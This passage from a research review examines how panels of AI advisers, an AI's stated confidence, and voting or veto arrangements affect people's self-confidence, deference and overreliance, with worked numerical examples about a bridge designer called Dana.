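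Unanimous panels were more accurate than split ones, so it generally makes sense to follow them more often. This is less clear for someone who has already reached a different answer. On the income task, people who at first disagreed with a unanimous panel adopted its answer 84% of the time but ended up right only 57% of the time, so the panel must have been wrong in at least a quarter of these cases. People probably disagree with unanimous panels mostly on hard cases, where the panels are less accurate than they are overall.

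The rise in confidence from 3.90 to 4.41 also doesn't measure how sure people feel after every AI has opposed them. The ratings cover all the unanimous cases, including many in which the three AIs agreed with the person from the start.

It is also not obvious why confidence should fall when the AIs split. Suppose Dana is 70% sure of an answer and consults three independent AIs, each right 70% of the time. If they split two to one, two opposing opinions cancel, leaving one. She should be about 84% sure if the remaining opinion supports her answer and 50% sure if it opposes it, and her average confidence over many such splits should stay at 70%. A general fall makes sense only if the split gives her other information, most plausibly that the case is hard.

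### How much dissent it takes

On the income task, people switched in 88% of disagreements when the panel of five AIs was unanimous, 74% when it split four to one, and 30% when it split three to two. A single dissenting AI reduced switching more on the other tasks, from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even one dissenting AI can make people more cautious. The switching rates fit this conclusion, but the confidence ratings fit it only for three-member panels. When five-member panels split four to one, confidence rose slightly on all three tasks, but never significantly. When they split three to two, it fell on all three, including a drop from 3.79 to 3.17 on the income task. A narrow margin, rather than dissent alone, seems to make people less sure.

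Narrow margins may also explain why five AIs were no better than three. Accuracy improved after people saw a four-to-one division but not after a three-to-two one. If the AIs were independent, a three-to-two division would be as informative as a two-to-one division, because the majority leads by one AI in both. But people followed the majority less often after three to two than after two to one: 30% versus 44% for income, 21% versus 28% for reoffending, and 28% versus 35% for dating. They may have responded to the proportion of AIs on each side, although the difference in numbers mattered more, or they may have struggled to weigh five explanations at once.

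### Evidence or pressure?

Participants in these panels reported little pressure. Their average ratings of how pushy the AIs seemed ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no significant difference between one AI and several. People who felt more pressure switched more in one of the six groups with several AIs, and people who thought the AIs were more intelligent switched more in two of the six. The researchers calculated 18 correlations of this kind, so about one should look significant by chance.

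Participants' explanations differed. One wrote, "When thinking in terms of majority voting, I decided to change my opinion." Another, faced with an AI majority, wrote, "I felt I had to go along."

A second study gives better evidence against social pressure as the explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba showed 88 new participants the same kind of three-AI panel, but gave each AI a name, a photograph of a face and a conversational tone. If people were following the AIs to fit in, they should have followed the more human-like ones more often. The switch fraction hardly changed for income (64% with plain AIs, 63% with human-like ones) or reoffending (40% and 41%). For dating, it was higher with human-like AIs (45% and 52%), but not significantly.

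Song and colleagues found the reverse, with several AIs creating pressure without seeming any better informed than one. They analysed data from 93 people who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the person on one topic and disagreed on the other. Every group heard the same arguments, which were either all made by one agent or divided among three or five.

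People opposed by three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those opposed by one agent moved 0.16 points away. The effect of five agents was not significantly larger than that of one. People reported feeling more pressure to agree with three agents (3.85 out of 7) and five (3.75) than with one (2.94). Their ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly, and about a third of participants found the opposing arguments convincing regardless of the number of agents.

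Song and colleagues suggest that five agents seemed so pushy that people resisted. Their groups had only about 30 members each, so the apparent drop in effect from three agents to five may be noise. The agent that hosted the discussion may have added to the pressure by announcing when the others agreed. One participant said that this "for a split second made me feel like an outsider".

Two differences between the experiments help reconcile their results. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the extra agents added no new arguments, so listeners had no good reason to find five agents more informative than one, and the topics had no answer that anyone could check. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, each extra AI gave its own prediction and reasons, and every case had a right answer. People may well treat agreement among AIs as evidence when the AIs seem to have reached it separately, and as pressure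 when they seem to be repeating one another.

### Three AIs in a group chat

Researchers at UNIST, a South Korean university, controlled how many AI agents agreed with each participant. Each of the 127 participants discussed one factual claim (such as "Koalas belong to the bear family") and one question of values with three AI agents. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the last group, the discussion began the same way, but the two supporting agents switched to opposing the participant in the third and fourth rounds.

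Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the discussion and after each of its four rounds. On questions of values, the pattern of agreement made almost no difference. The table shows the results for factual claims. Every row except the last is an average over the four later ratings, calculated from the researchers' fitted model.

| Factual claims | All three opposed | Lone dissenter | Dissent spread |
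|---|---|---|---|
| Size of opinion change, in either direction | 31 points | 24 points | 18 points |
| Net movement away from first opinion | 12 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Net rise in confidence | 16 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Changed sides at least once | 46% | 26% | 37% |

A united majority produced the largest changes of opinion in either direction, about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations larger than those in the spreading-dissent group. On average, however, three opponents moved people no further from their first opinion than one opponent did, even though two agents argued against the lone dissenter. Some people facing a united majority must have moved towards it while others became more committed to their first opinion. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many people changed sides.

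The same distinction applies to confidence. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop paper on this experiment, Lee and Lee (2026) write that majority consensus "inflates confidence". They base this on the size of the changes in confidence, which counts falls as much as rises. When the researchers counted rises and falls separately, the united majority did not raise confidence reliably more than either of the other patterns.

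Confidence rose in every group, including by an average of 16 points among people whom all three agents had contradicted. Their confidence may have risen despite this opposition partly because nearly half of them changed sides at some point and were then rating their confidence in a new opinion. Others may have become surer by thinking about the question for longer. The experiment can't test this because it had no group that did so without the agents.

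The only reliable difference in net confidence came at the end, when people who had watched dissent spread were surer than those with a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. But the two groups received the same treatment for the first two rounds, and the gap between them in the fitted model was already about 11 points after the second round, compared with 14 after the fourth. Most of the gap therefore opened before any agent had changed sides, so chance may account for much of it.

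Participants' comments support the idea that people judge whether AIs are independent. Some who faced a united majority grew suspicious, and one wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted." People also trusted the agents less when all three opposed them than when one did. The three groups did not differ reliably in their reports of answering against their true beliefs because of pressure.

### Believing that a partner is an AI

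In all these experiments, people knew that their advisers were AIs. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people have to guess which members of their group are AIs. They put participants in groups of 24, in which the share of AI agents ranged from none to three-quarters. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired and each described the same abstract shape as their partner. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

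Afterwards, the human participants reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. They were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI (regression coefficient −0.46) and more willing when the description was close to the group's typical wording (0.23).

The reluctance disappeared when AIs outnumbered people. In the group with 18 agents and six people, participants were more willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI. But they agreed less with the description their group settled on than people in groups with few agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people conformed to wording that had become central in the group without being persuaded it was better.

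That pattern resembles normative influence, but the game rewarded similar descriptions, so copying the majority was also a good way to play. The reversal depends on only six people. Participants also guessed who was an AI, so they may have attributed the descriptions they disliked to AIs, which would produce the same reluctance. The experiment measured willingness to adopt wording, not confidence, and the task had no correct description. Still, it gives some reason to think that people could resist one AI teammate and yield to several without deciding that the AIs were right.

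### When the AI states how sure it is

An AI's stated confidence seems to be a more direct sign of how reliable an answer is than agreement among AIs. *As Confidence Aligns* examined how it affects people's own confidence. The 270 participants, all in the United States, each made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. Participants' own answers were right about 64% of the time.

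For each question, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating between 51% and 100%. In the middle stage, they did this before seeing the AI's answer and confidence. The researchers averaged each person's ratings over the 40 questions in a stage and called the result self-confidence, although it is average decision confidence.

The gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4% shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people began working with the AI. After the AI was removed, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants rated their confidence in each answer before seeing the AI's, so its confidence on the current question can't have caused the change, and they must have been carrying something over from earlier questions.

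Half the participants learned after every question whether they had been right, and this weakened the effect:

| Change in the gap since the first stage, in standard deviations | No feedback | Immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| While working with the AI | −0.53 | −0.32 |
| Alone again afterwards | −0.41 | −0.18 (not significant) |

This is probably because feedback gave people a better guide to their own accuracy. A person who can see that she is right in 64% of cases has less reason to let her confidence drift towards 80%. But the difference between the two groups was modest, and feedback did not remove the effect while people were working with the AI.

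The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised, decided while the person watched, or acted as a "peer collaborator", in which case the more confident answer became the joint decision. This suggests that people don't need to depend on an AI's answers for its confidence to affect them, but with 45 people in each combination of role and feedback, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

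A general rise in confidence could also plausibly explain why the gap shrank, since most participants began less confident than the AI. Practice or the mere presence of a capable partner could have caused such a rise. The researchers point out that some people who began above 80.4% came down, which a general rise would not predict. But people who give unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time, whatever happens in between. That tendency and a general rise could together produce the whole pattern.

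No group worked with an AI that didn't state its confidence, a comparison that would have helped to show whether imitation or practice changed people's confidence. An even better test would give everyone the same AI answers and vary only the stated confidence, say 65% for some people and 90% for others. If people's own confidence moved towards the figure they saw, practice could not be the reason. The researchers favour imitation, partly because earlier experiments without AI found that people's confidence becomes more alike when they can see each other's.

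### What happens to calibration

Whether moving towards the AI's confidence is a mistake depends on which answer a person is rating. Suppose Dana is right 64% of the time and an independent AI is right 80% of the time. When they agree, their answer has about an 88% chance of being right. When they disagree and she adopts the AI's answer, that answer has about a 69% chance. If she always switches when they disagree, her confidence in her final answers should average 80% over many questions, the same as the AI's.

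While participants who received advice were working with the AI, their average confidence in their final answers was 3.0 percentage points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. They had good reason to adopt the AI's confidence, since they often adopted its answer too.

But working with the AI did not make their first answers any more accurate. Someone who is right 64% of the time becomes more overconfident if her average confidence rating rises from 72% to 76%. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Among them, those whose confidence was closest to the AI's had the largest calibration errors, with a correlation of −0.80 between the confidence gap and the error after adjusting for accuracy. That correlation is mostly arithmetic, since an overconfident person's calibration error must grow if her confidence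 rises and her accuracy stays the same.

Another 25 participants were both overconfident and more confident than the AI, so lowering their confidence towards the AI's improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident and less confident than the AI, so raising their confidence towards the AI's helped until it exceeded their accuracy.

People's confidence also became a poorer guide to their accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 while they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, and neither differed significantly from zero.

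This is especially a problem when confidence decides whose answer is used. People with larger calibration errors tended to be in less accurate pairs, and the correlation was stronger under the peer collaborator arrangement (−0.43) than when the AI only advised (−0.22). Suppose Dana's team used the same rule, and months of working with a confident AI had raised her typical rating from 72% to 76% without improving her bridge designs. She would win more of her disagreements with the AI, including some that she should lose.

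## When does changed confidence turn into deference or overreliance?

A change in confidence affects a team only if it changes what someone does. People tend to defer to an AI when they are less sure of themselves and surer of it. Whether deferring helps depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the case at hand. In the studies below, people either took advice from an AI or chose whether it should answer for them, but none of the AIs had a vote.

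### When losing confidence helps

Suppose Dana must say which of two bridges is stronger, and can either answer herself or let Alpha answer. Half the pairs are easy and half are hard. She gets 90% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones right, while Alpha gets 70% of each right. Dana knows how good Alpha is, and lets Alpha answer whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right.

| Dana's self-assessment | How sure she is on easy pairs | How sure she is on hard pairs | Pairs she hands over | Accuracy of the answers |
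|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90% | 55% | Hard | 80% |
| Overconfident | 95% | 75% | None | 72.5% |
| Underconfident | 65% | 50% | All | 70% |

If the overconfident Dana became 10 points less sure of everything, she would start handing over the hard pairs, and accuracy would rise to 80%. The same fall would harm a Dana who was 75% sure on easy pairs and 55% sure on hard ones, because she would already be handing over the right questions. After losing 10 points, she would hand over the easy pairs too, and accuracy would drop from 80% to 70%. The well-calibrated Dana could lose 10 points and make the same choices, because her confidence on each kind of pair would stay on the same side of Alpha's 70%.

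Good calibration is not enough for Dana to benefit from Alpha. She also needs to know which of her answers are weak. She is right 72.5% of the time overall, so if she reported 72.5% confidence in her answer to every pair, her calibration would be perfect, but she would hand no pairs over to Alpha and gain nothing from it.

### From confidence to delegation

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how strongly self-confidence predicts this choice. The paper is the original report of the 240-person experiment that they reanalysed in *The Belief Update Gate*. Participants did the three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images.

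Without knowing what the AI would say, participants had to decide whether to let it answer. After each round, they rated their confidence in both their own ability to do the task and the AI's accuracy.

The researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how the log-odds of a choice change with each factor. In simplified form:

log-odds of delegating = −1.08 × self-confidence after the previous round + adjustments for the task, the round and the order of tasks

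Self-confidence runs from 0 to 1 here, and its coefficient of −1.08 was clearly different from zero (p = .001). The odds of delegating for someone with complete self-confidence would be about a third of those for someone with none (e^−1.08 = 0.34). Few people's confidence changes that much, so the effect is modest in practice. A 10-point rise (0.1 on this scale) multiplies the odds by 0.90. If a person with a 50% chance of delegating lost 20 points of self-confidence, that chance would rise to about 55%.

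People who believed the AI was more accurate delegated more. In a model with both factors, the coefficients were −1.54 for self-confidence and +1.92 for belief in the AI. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, a 20-point drop in self-confidence would raise that chance to 58%, and a 20-point rise in belief in the AI would raise it to 59%. The effect of self-confidence looks larger here than in a model without belief in the AI, probably because people who rated themselves highly also tended to rate the AI highly, which partly hid the effect.

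In Chong and colleagues' chess study, by contrast, only self-confidence drove people's decisions. The chess players could see the AI's suggestion and judge it for themselves. Participants who had to decide before seeing an answer had only the AI's record to go on, which may be why their opinion of the AI mattered more.

Self-confidence before the first round of a task did not significantly predict delegation (−0.23, p = .710). This estimate comes from 720 choices, and its margin of error (about −1.4 to +1.0) includes the −1.08 estimate from the full data, so it is too imprecise to show that confidence matters only once people have some experience of the task.

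The researchers also did not change anyone's self-confidence, so another factor could explain the link between low self-confidence and delegation. For example, someone who finds grammar questions tedious might report low confidence and also delegate to save effort.

Confidence in the AI may carry over to tasks where it is less deserved. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who had just watched it answer nine out of ten image questions correctly could start the grammar task expecting too much of it. But when Biswas and colleagues looked only at differences within each person, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of it may reflect that some people rate AI highly whatever the task.

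### Asking for advice

The experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* tested the same link in a more open-ended task. In the first, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could ask to see a plan written by ChatGPT. They asked 81% of the time. People with more self-confidence asked less often (a coefficient of −1.68 per standard deviation), and people with more confidence in the AI asked more often (+1.64). A person one standard deviation more self-confident than another had less than a fifth of the other's odds of asking.

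Asking ChatGPT for help made people's plans better overall. The plans written with its advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those written without it. But the researchers had deleted an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans, and only 15% of the plans written with advice included that step, compared with 30% of the others.

People who ask for advice may differ from people who don't, so the second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. GPT-4 scored the plans in both experiments. The differences were smaller in the second but in the same direction. People with advice included fewer of the deleted steps than people without it (18% compared with 25%), but their plans covered more of the model answer (56% compared with 44%). Relying on the AI was therefore sensible overall, but people relied on it too much when they didn't check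 for what it had left out.

Random assignment also makes it possible to test whether advice changes confidence, which could then affect how much advice people take next time. Advice raised people's confidence in the AI. The researchers conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence is weak. Average self-confidence after planning was no higher with advice than without. The conclusion rests on a small difference (p = .042) in how closely people's ratings after an event followed their ratings before it.

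Neither change lasted. Before the final event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice did not differ significantly from the others in their confidence in themselves or in the AI. The experiment therefore showed no sign of a cycle like the one self-blame may have caused among the chess players, but people received advice on only two events, which is little time for a cycle to develop.

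### Why experts rejected right answers

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports on two tournaments of quizbowl, a competitive team quiz, in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with a pool of 16 AI agents. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw two AI teammates' answers, with each AI's stated confidence and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time.

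The researchers counted it as underreliance when a team kept a wrong first answer even though an AI had offered the right one, and as overreliance when a team switched from a right first answer to an AI's wrong one.

| Situation | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Team confident in its first answer | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Team unsure | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| The two AIs agreed | 0.7% | 0.0% |
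| The two AIs disagreed | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| At least one AI backed the team's first answer | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither AI backed it | 2.0% | 12.9% |

Some of these rates are rough: the 8.8%, 64.5% and 12.9% each come from fewer than 65 cases.

Confidence affected the two errors in opposite ways. Confident teams kept a wrong answer in about one in six of the cases where an AI could have corrected them, while unsure teams almost never did. But some of the unsure teams had no answer to defend. The overall figure of 3.9% therefore overstates how open these experts were to correction when they were confident.

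The teams lost more points by rejecting right answers from the AIs than by accepting wrong ones, because they rejected right answers at more than twice the rate. On about 38% of questions, the team was wrong at first and at least one AI was right. With underreliance of 3.9% on those questions, a team would lose about 1.5% of all questions. With overreliance of 1.7% on the 43% of questions it had right at first, it would lose about 0.7%.

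Overreliance was probably rare because when a team was right, at least one of these strong AIs usually agreed, so the team seldom faced united opposition. Teams did sometimes follow bad advice, giving up a right answer 12.9% of the time when neither AI agreed with it. With weaker AIs, overreliance could easily have done more harm than underreliance.

Expertise may add to the problem by making people more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Strong teams tended to rely too little on the AIs and weak teams too much, and the teams with the best balance were of middling strength.

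Agreement between the AIs was a good guide in these tournaments. When both gave the same answer, teams rarely made a mistake by following or rejecting it. When one AI supported the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, however, teams kept their wrong answer 64.5% of the time, or 81% if they had been confident in it.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because a team with one AI on its side has a two-to-one majority, which would normally be a good reason to feel more confident. To show bias, the researchers would need to report how often a team's answer was right when exactly one AI supported it, but their rates for right answers combine cases where one AI supported the team with cases where both did.

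Other cues helped less than agreement did. When teams chose between conflicting answers based on the AIs' stated confidence, they were right only about half the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, making teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

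Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they had more reason to trust their own judgment. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public managed 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by switching answers. The two groups still responded differently to advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability, and the researchers did not ask how confident participants were in each answer.

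Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the advice was likely to be. They switched nearly twice as often when the source had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Military training could explain this, but so could West Point's selection of students or the timing of the survey, which the public took in 2022, three years before the cadets did.

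The results for underreliance are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from overreliance does not make them more willing to accept good advice. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the numbers expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (about 1,560 and 524). If all those rounds were counted, a participant who agreed with a correct AI from the start and kept her answer would be recorded as rejecting its advice.

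Even a correct count wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish people who distrusted the AI from people who were confident in their first answer.

### Calibrating self-confidence

People may underrely on AI because they are too sure of wrong answers, and overrely on it because they are too unsure of right ones. If so, better calibration should reduce both errors. Ma and colleagues tested this in three studies of income predictions. In the first, with 94 people, calibration error correlated with both underreliance (0.40) and overreliance (0.34). Differences in ability may explain part of these correlations, because people who are bad at a task tend to have larger calibration errors and end up with more wrong answers.

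The researchers then tried three ways of improving calibration:

- Before rating their confidence, participants named the features of a profile that pointed to the opposite answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- Participants bet coins on their predictions from an account that the researchers later converted into a cash bonus.
- After each prediction, participants learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. After a batch of predictions, they saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.

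In the second study, which involved no AI, the first and third methods brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy than in a group that received no help, but looking for reasons to be wrong took more mental effort and participants liked it less. In the third study, where participants also received AI advice, calibration reduced underreliance and improved their decisions but did not reduce overreliance.

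A plausible explanation is that most poorly calibrated people are overconfident, so calibration mostly lowers their confidence. This makes them more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. To resist wrong advice, people need more confidence in the specific answers they have right, which is harder to teach than how often they are wrong overall.

Later studies support the use of feedback but also suggest its limits. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people's confidence drifted less towards the AI's when they were told after every question whether they had been right, but it still drifted while they worked together. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quizbowl teams improved from 27% to 75% over the rounds at picking the right answer when their AIs disagreed. Feedback may not explain this gain, because the topics changed from round to round and no comparison group played without learning the results.

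### Shaping confidence to a target

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) consider the more controversial remedy of moving a person's confidence to whatever level would produce the best decision. They had 121 people read short summaries of companies' calls with investors, predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days, and then make a final prediction after seeing an AI's. When the AI disagreed with their first prediction, participants adopted its answer 42% of the time if their confidence was below the median and 23% of the time if it was above.

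The researchers used differences like this to estimate how far confidence shaping could improve team performance. They estimated a gain of 47.6% in a scenario where confident people reject right advice, and 51.6% in one where unsure people accept wrong advice. They summarise these as an improvement of nearly 50%.

Those figures need a lot of qualification. The researchers obtained them by assuming perfect control over people's confidence, not by changing it. They also assumed that a confident person who became unsure would accept advice as often as people who were already unsure. That assumption could easily fail, because people may feel unsure mainly on harder cases, or those who feel unsure may be more inclined to take advice in general. The gains are also relative changes in how often people accept advice, not increases in accuracy. Going from accepting 20% of right advice to accepting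 30% would count as a gain of 50%.

A system that could perfectly control people's confidence would also need to detect when the AI was wrong, so that it could raise their confidence in those cases and lower it when the AI was right. But if it could detect the AI's errors, it could simply correct the AI's answers and leave people's confidence alone.

Takayanagi and colleagues also explored whether shaping people's confidence is feasible. Simple models predicted with 67% accuracy whether a person would be more or less confident than the median, compared with about 50% for guessing. Participants' confidence was also related to the emotional tone of a summary, which the researchers varied while keeping the facts the same. They suggest that changing a text's tone could be a first step towards shaping the reader's confidence.

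### Is lowering someone's confidence manipulation?

Suppose an investment company rewrites a summary in a gloomier tone so that an analyst will doubt her own forecast and accept the AI's. The new wording bypasses her judgement because it gives her no new reason for doubt, and it would probably stop working if she knew its purpose. If she is right 70% of the time but accepts the AI's advice only when her confidence falls to 50%, the company has to make her underrate herself. She may then carry that doubt into decisions she makes without the AI.

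A defender of shaping could reply that overconfidence can harm other people. The patients of a doctor who overrates her own diagnoses would be safer if she listened to a more accurate AI, however she came to do so. But if she is overconfident, showing her how often her diagnoses had proved wrong should also lower her confidence. She could then check the record, dispute it or point out that her cases were unusually hard.

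Takayanagi and colleagues distinguish shaping, which moves confidence to a chosen target, from calibration, which brings it into line with a person's actual performance. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that calibration respects people's autonomy, unlike interfaces that nudge them towards a particular choice. Accurate feedback may greatly lower a person's confidence without manipulating her, because it gives her evidence and would have raised her confidence if she had been underrating herself.

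Even accurate feedback can mislead. In Katyal and colleagues' experiments, the rigged auditor lowered people's estimates of their performance by checking mostly their wrong answers. An employer could do the same by telling staff whenever they were wrong to overrule the AI but never when they were right to overrule it. Feedback needs to cover a fair sample of both. Asking people only why they might be wrong is also one-sided, even though it is open and honest, and it does little to help someone who is already too unsure.

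Designers can also lower people's confidence without meaning to. Biswas and colleagues warn that opaque feedback, overassertive suggestions and presenting an AI as an "expert" may erode users' self-confidence and push them towards overreliance. A company could check for this by asking users, before they start using the AI and again some months later, how many of their last 20 unaided answers they think were right. If their estimates have fallen but their accuracy has not, the design has probably led them to underestimate their own ability.

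## Should an AI have a vote, only advice, or the final say?

The harm from a change in Dana's confidence depends on who makes the decision. If she has the final say, too much self-doubt leads her to accept bad advice. In a vote, she can lose even when she is right and confident.

Advice is the better default when people can tell their strong answers from their weak ones. A vote works better when people stick to wrong answers and the AIs make different mistakes. These conclusions rest mostly on arithmetic with invented numbers, because none of the studies below directly compared these arrangements or measured how each affected self-confidence. The evidence comes from human and AI answers that researchers combined afterwards, an experiment on AI influence over shared resources, and a board of directors with an AI member.

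### Who can overrule whom

| Arrangement | Who can overrule whom | What Dana can learn from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Any two members can overrule the third | How the majority's choice did, which is her own choice only if an AI votes for it |
| Weighted votes | Members with more than half the total weight can overrule the rest | The same, plus how the team rates her, if she can see the weights |
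| AI advice, human decision | Dana can overrule the AIs | How her final choice did, including when she rejected the advice |
| Human veto | Dana can block the AIs' choice but not impose her own | How the choices she allowed did, but not the ones she blocked |
| AI decision | The AI can overrule Dana | How good the AI is |

When there are only two options, Dana can score her own answer under any of these arrangements, as long as she writes it down first. In bridge design, what she learns depends heavily on whose proposals the team tries.

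A veto creates the most misleading record. Suppose an AI's changes help the bridge 60% of the time, a helpful change earns 5 points, a harmful one loses 5, and a veto leaves the bridge unchanged.

| How Dana uses her veto | Harmful changes blocked | Helpful changes blocked | Average points per round | Success rate of the changes she allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 60% |
| Selectively | 50% | 20% | 1.4 | 71% |
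| Freely | 80% | 60% | 0.8 | 75% |

The veto helps the team when Dana uses it selectively, but when she uses it freely, the team does worse than it would with no veto, even though the success rate on the screen is at its highest. If Dana judged her vetoes by that rate, she would become more confident in them and block even more changes. The team could correct this by testing the blocked changes in software. This is easy for a truss, but it is much harder to find out how a rejected job applicant would have done.

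### Equal and weighted votes

If Dana and both AIs are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of rounds, and exactly two are right in 44.1%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group adds independent voters who are each right more than half the time.

If an AI that is right only 40% of the time replaces Beta, the majority's accuracy falls to 65.8%, and the team would do better to let Dana or Alpha decide alone. Hu and colleagues' finding that one weak AI can lower a voting team's performance is therefore expected from simple arithmetic.

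The standard remedy is to weight each vote by the log-odds of the member's accuracy:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Dana and Alpha each get a weight of 0.85, and the weak Beta gets −0.41. When Dana and Alpha agree, the team follows their choice. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the team does the opposite of Beta's vote, which is right 60% of the time. This raises the team's accuracy to 74.2%. Reversing Beta's vote only works when there are two options. With dozens of possible changes to a bridge, rejecting Beta's proposal doesn't identify which other change to make.

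The table shows the team's accuracy under both rules. Dana is right 70% of the time throughout, and her errors are independent of the AIs' errors. If all votes count equally, her vote decides the outcome only when the AIs split.

| The two AIs | Equal votes | Weighted votes | Rounds in which Dana's equal vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right 70% of the time, independent | 78.4% | 78.4% | 42% |
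| Both right 70% of the time, error correlation of 0.39 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 26% |
| Both right 70% of the time, copies of each other | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| One right 70% of the time and one 40%, independent | 65.8% | 74.2% | 54% |
| One right 90% of the time and one 70%, independent | 86.8% | 90.0% | 34% |

The correlation of 0.39 is the average Kohli measured among nine AI models. At that level, voting still improves on a single member, but Dana's vote matters much less often than "equal" suggests. If the AIs are copies of each other, her vote never changes the result, even if she is right 95% of the time.

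Weighting votes doesn't fix the problem of copies unless whoever sets the weights knows about the copies. Suppose Dana is right 80% of the time, which gives her a weight of 1.39. Two copies of an AI that is right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 1.69, so they overrule her whenever they disagree, and the team is right 70% of the time instead of the 80% she would get alone. The copies should share a single weight of 0.85.

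In the last row of the table, an AI that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, more than the other two members combined, so weighted voting gives it the final say even though everyone still votes. If the other two members are each right 70% of the time, this happens once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time. A team that adopts weighted votes and keeps upgrading its AIs may therefore end up giving an AI the final say without anyone explicitly choosing to.

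The team also has to estimate each member's weight from past accuracy. After 20 rounds, a member who is right 70% of the time will typically have scored anywhere from 60% to 80%, so early weights are mostly noise. If the screen displays the weights, they also serve as feedback, and Dana might think a low weight reflects her ability when it reflects two unlucky rounds.

### Weighting each answer by confidence

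A fixed weight treats all of Dana's answers alike, although she is surer of some than of others. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, developed a rule that uses this information. For a choice between options A and B, a simplified version is:

evidence for A = constant + b(human) × x(human) + b(AI) × x(AI)

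Each x is a member's confidence in their answer, positive if they chose A and negative if they chose B. The team chooses A if the total is positive. A logistic regression sets the b weights from past cases with known answers, so a member whose confidence has been a good predictor of the correct answer gets more influence. Each additional member adds another term.

Yáñez and colleagues tested the rule on a task in which AI models outperform experts. The participants, 171 neuroscientists, saw two versions of a neuroscience study's summary, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. They gave 503 answers to 100 such cases and rated their confidence in each answer. The AIs were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each model chose the version whose wording it predicted better, and its confidence was based on how much better it predicted that version than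 the other.

The experts were right about 70% of the time overall, 82% when their confidence was high and 63% when it was low. Adding a human to any team of one, two or three models improved the team's accuracy, even though the models were more accurate than the humans. Cases that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, while the experts struggled with different ones, so adding a human brought in more new information than adding another model would have.

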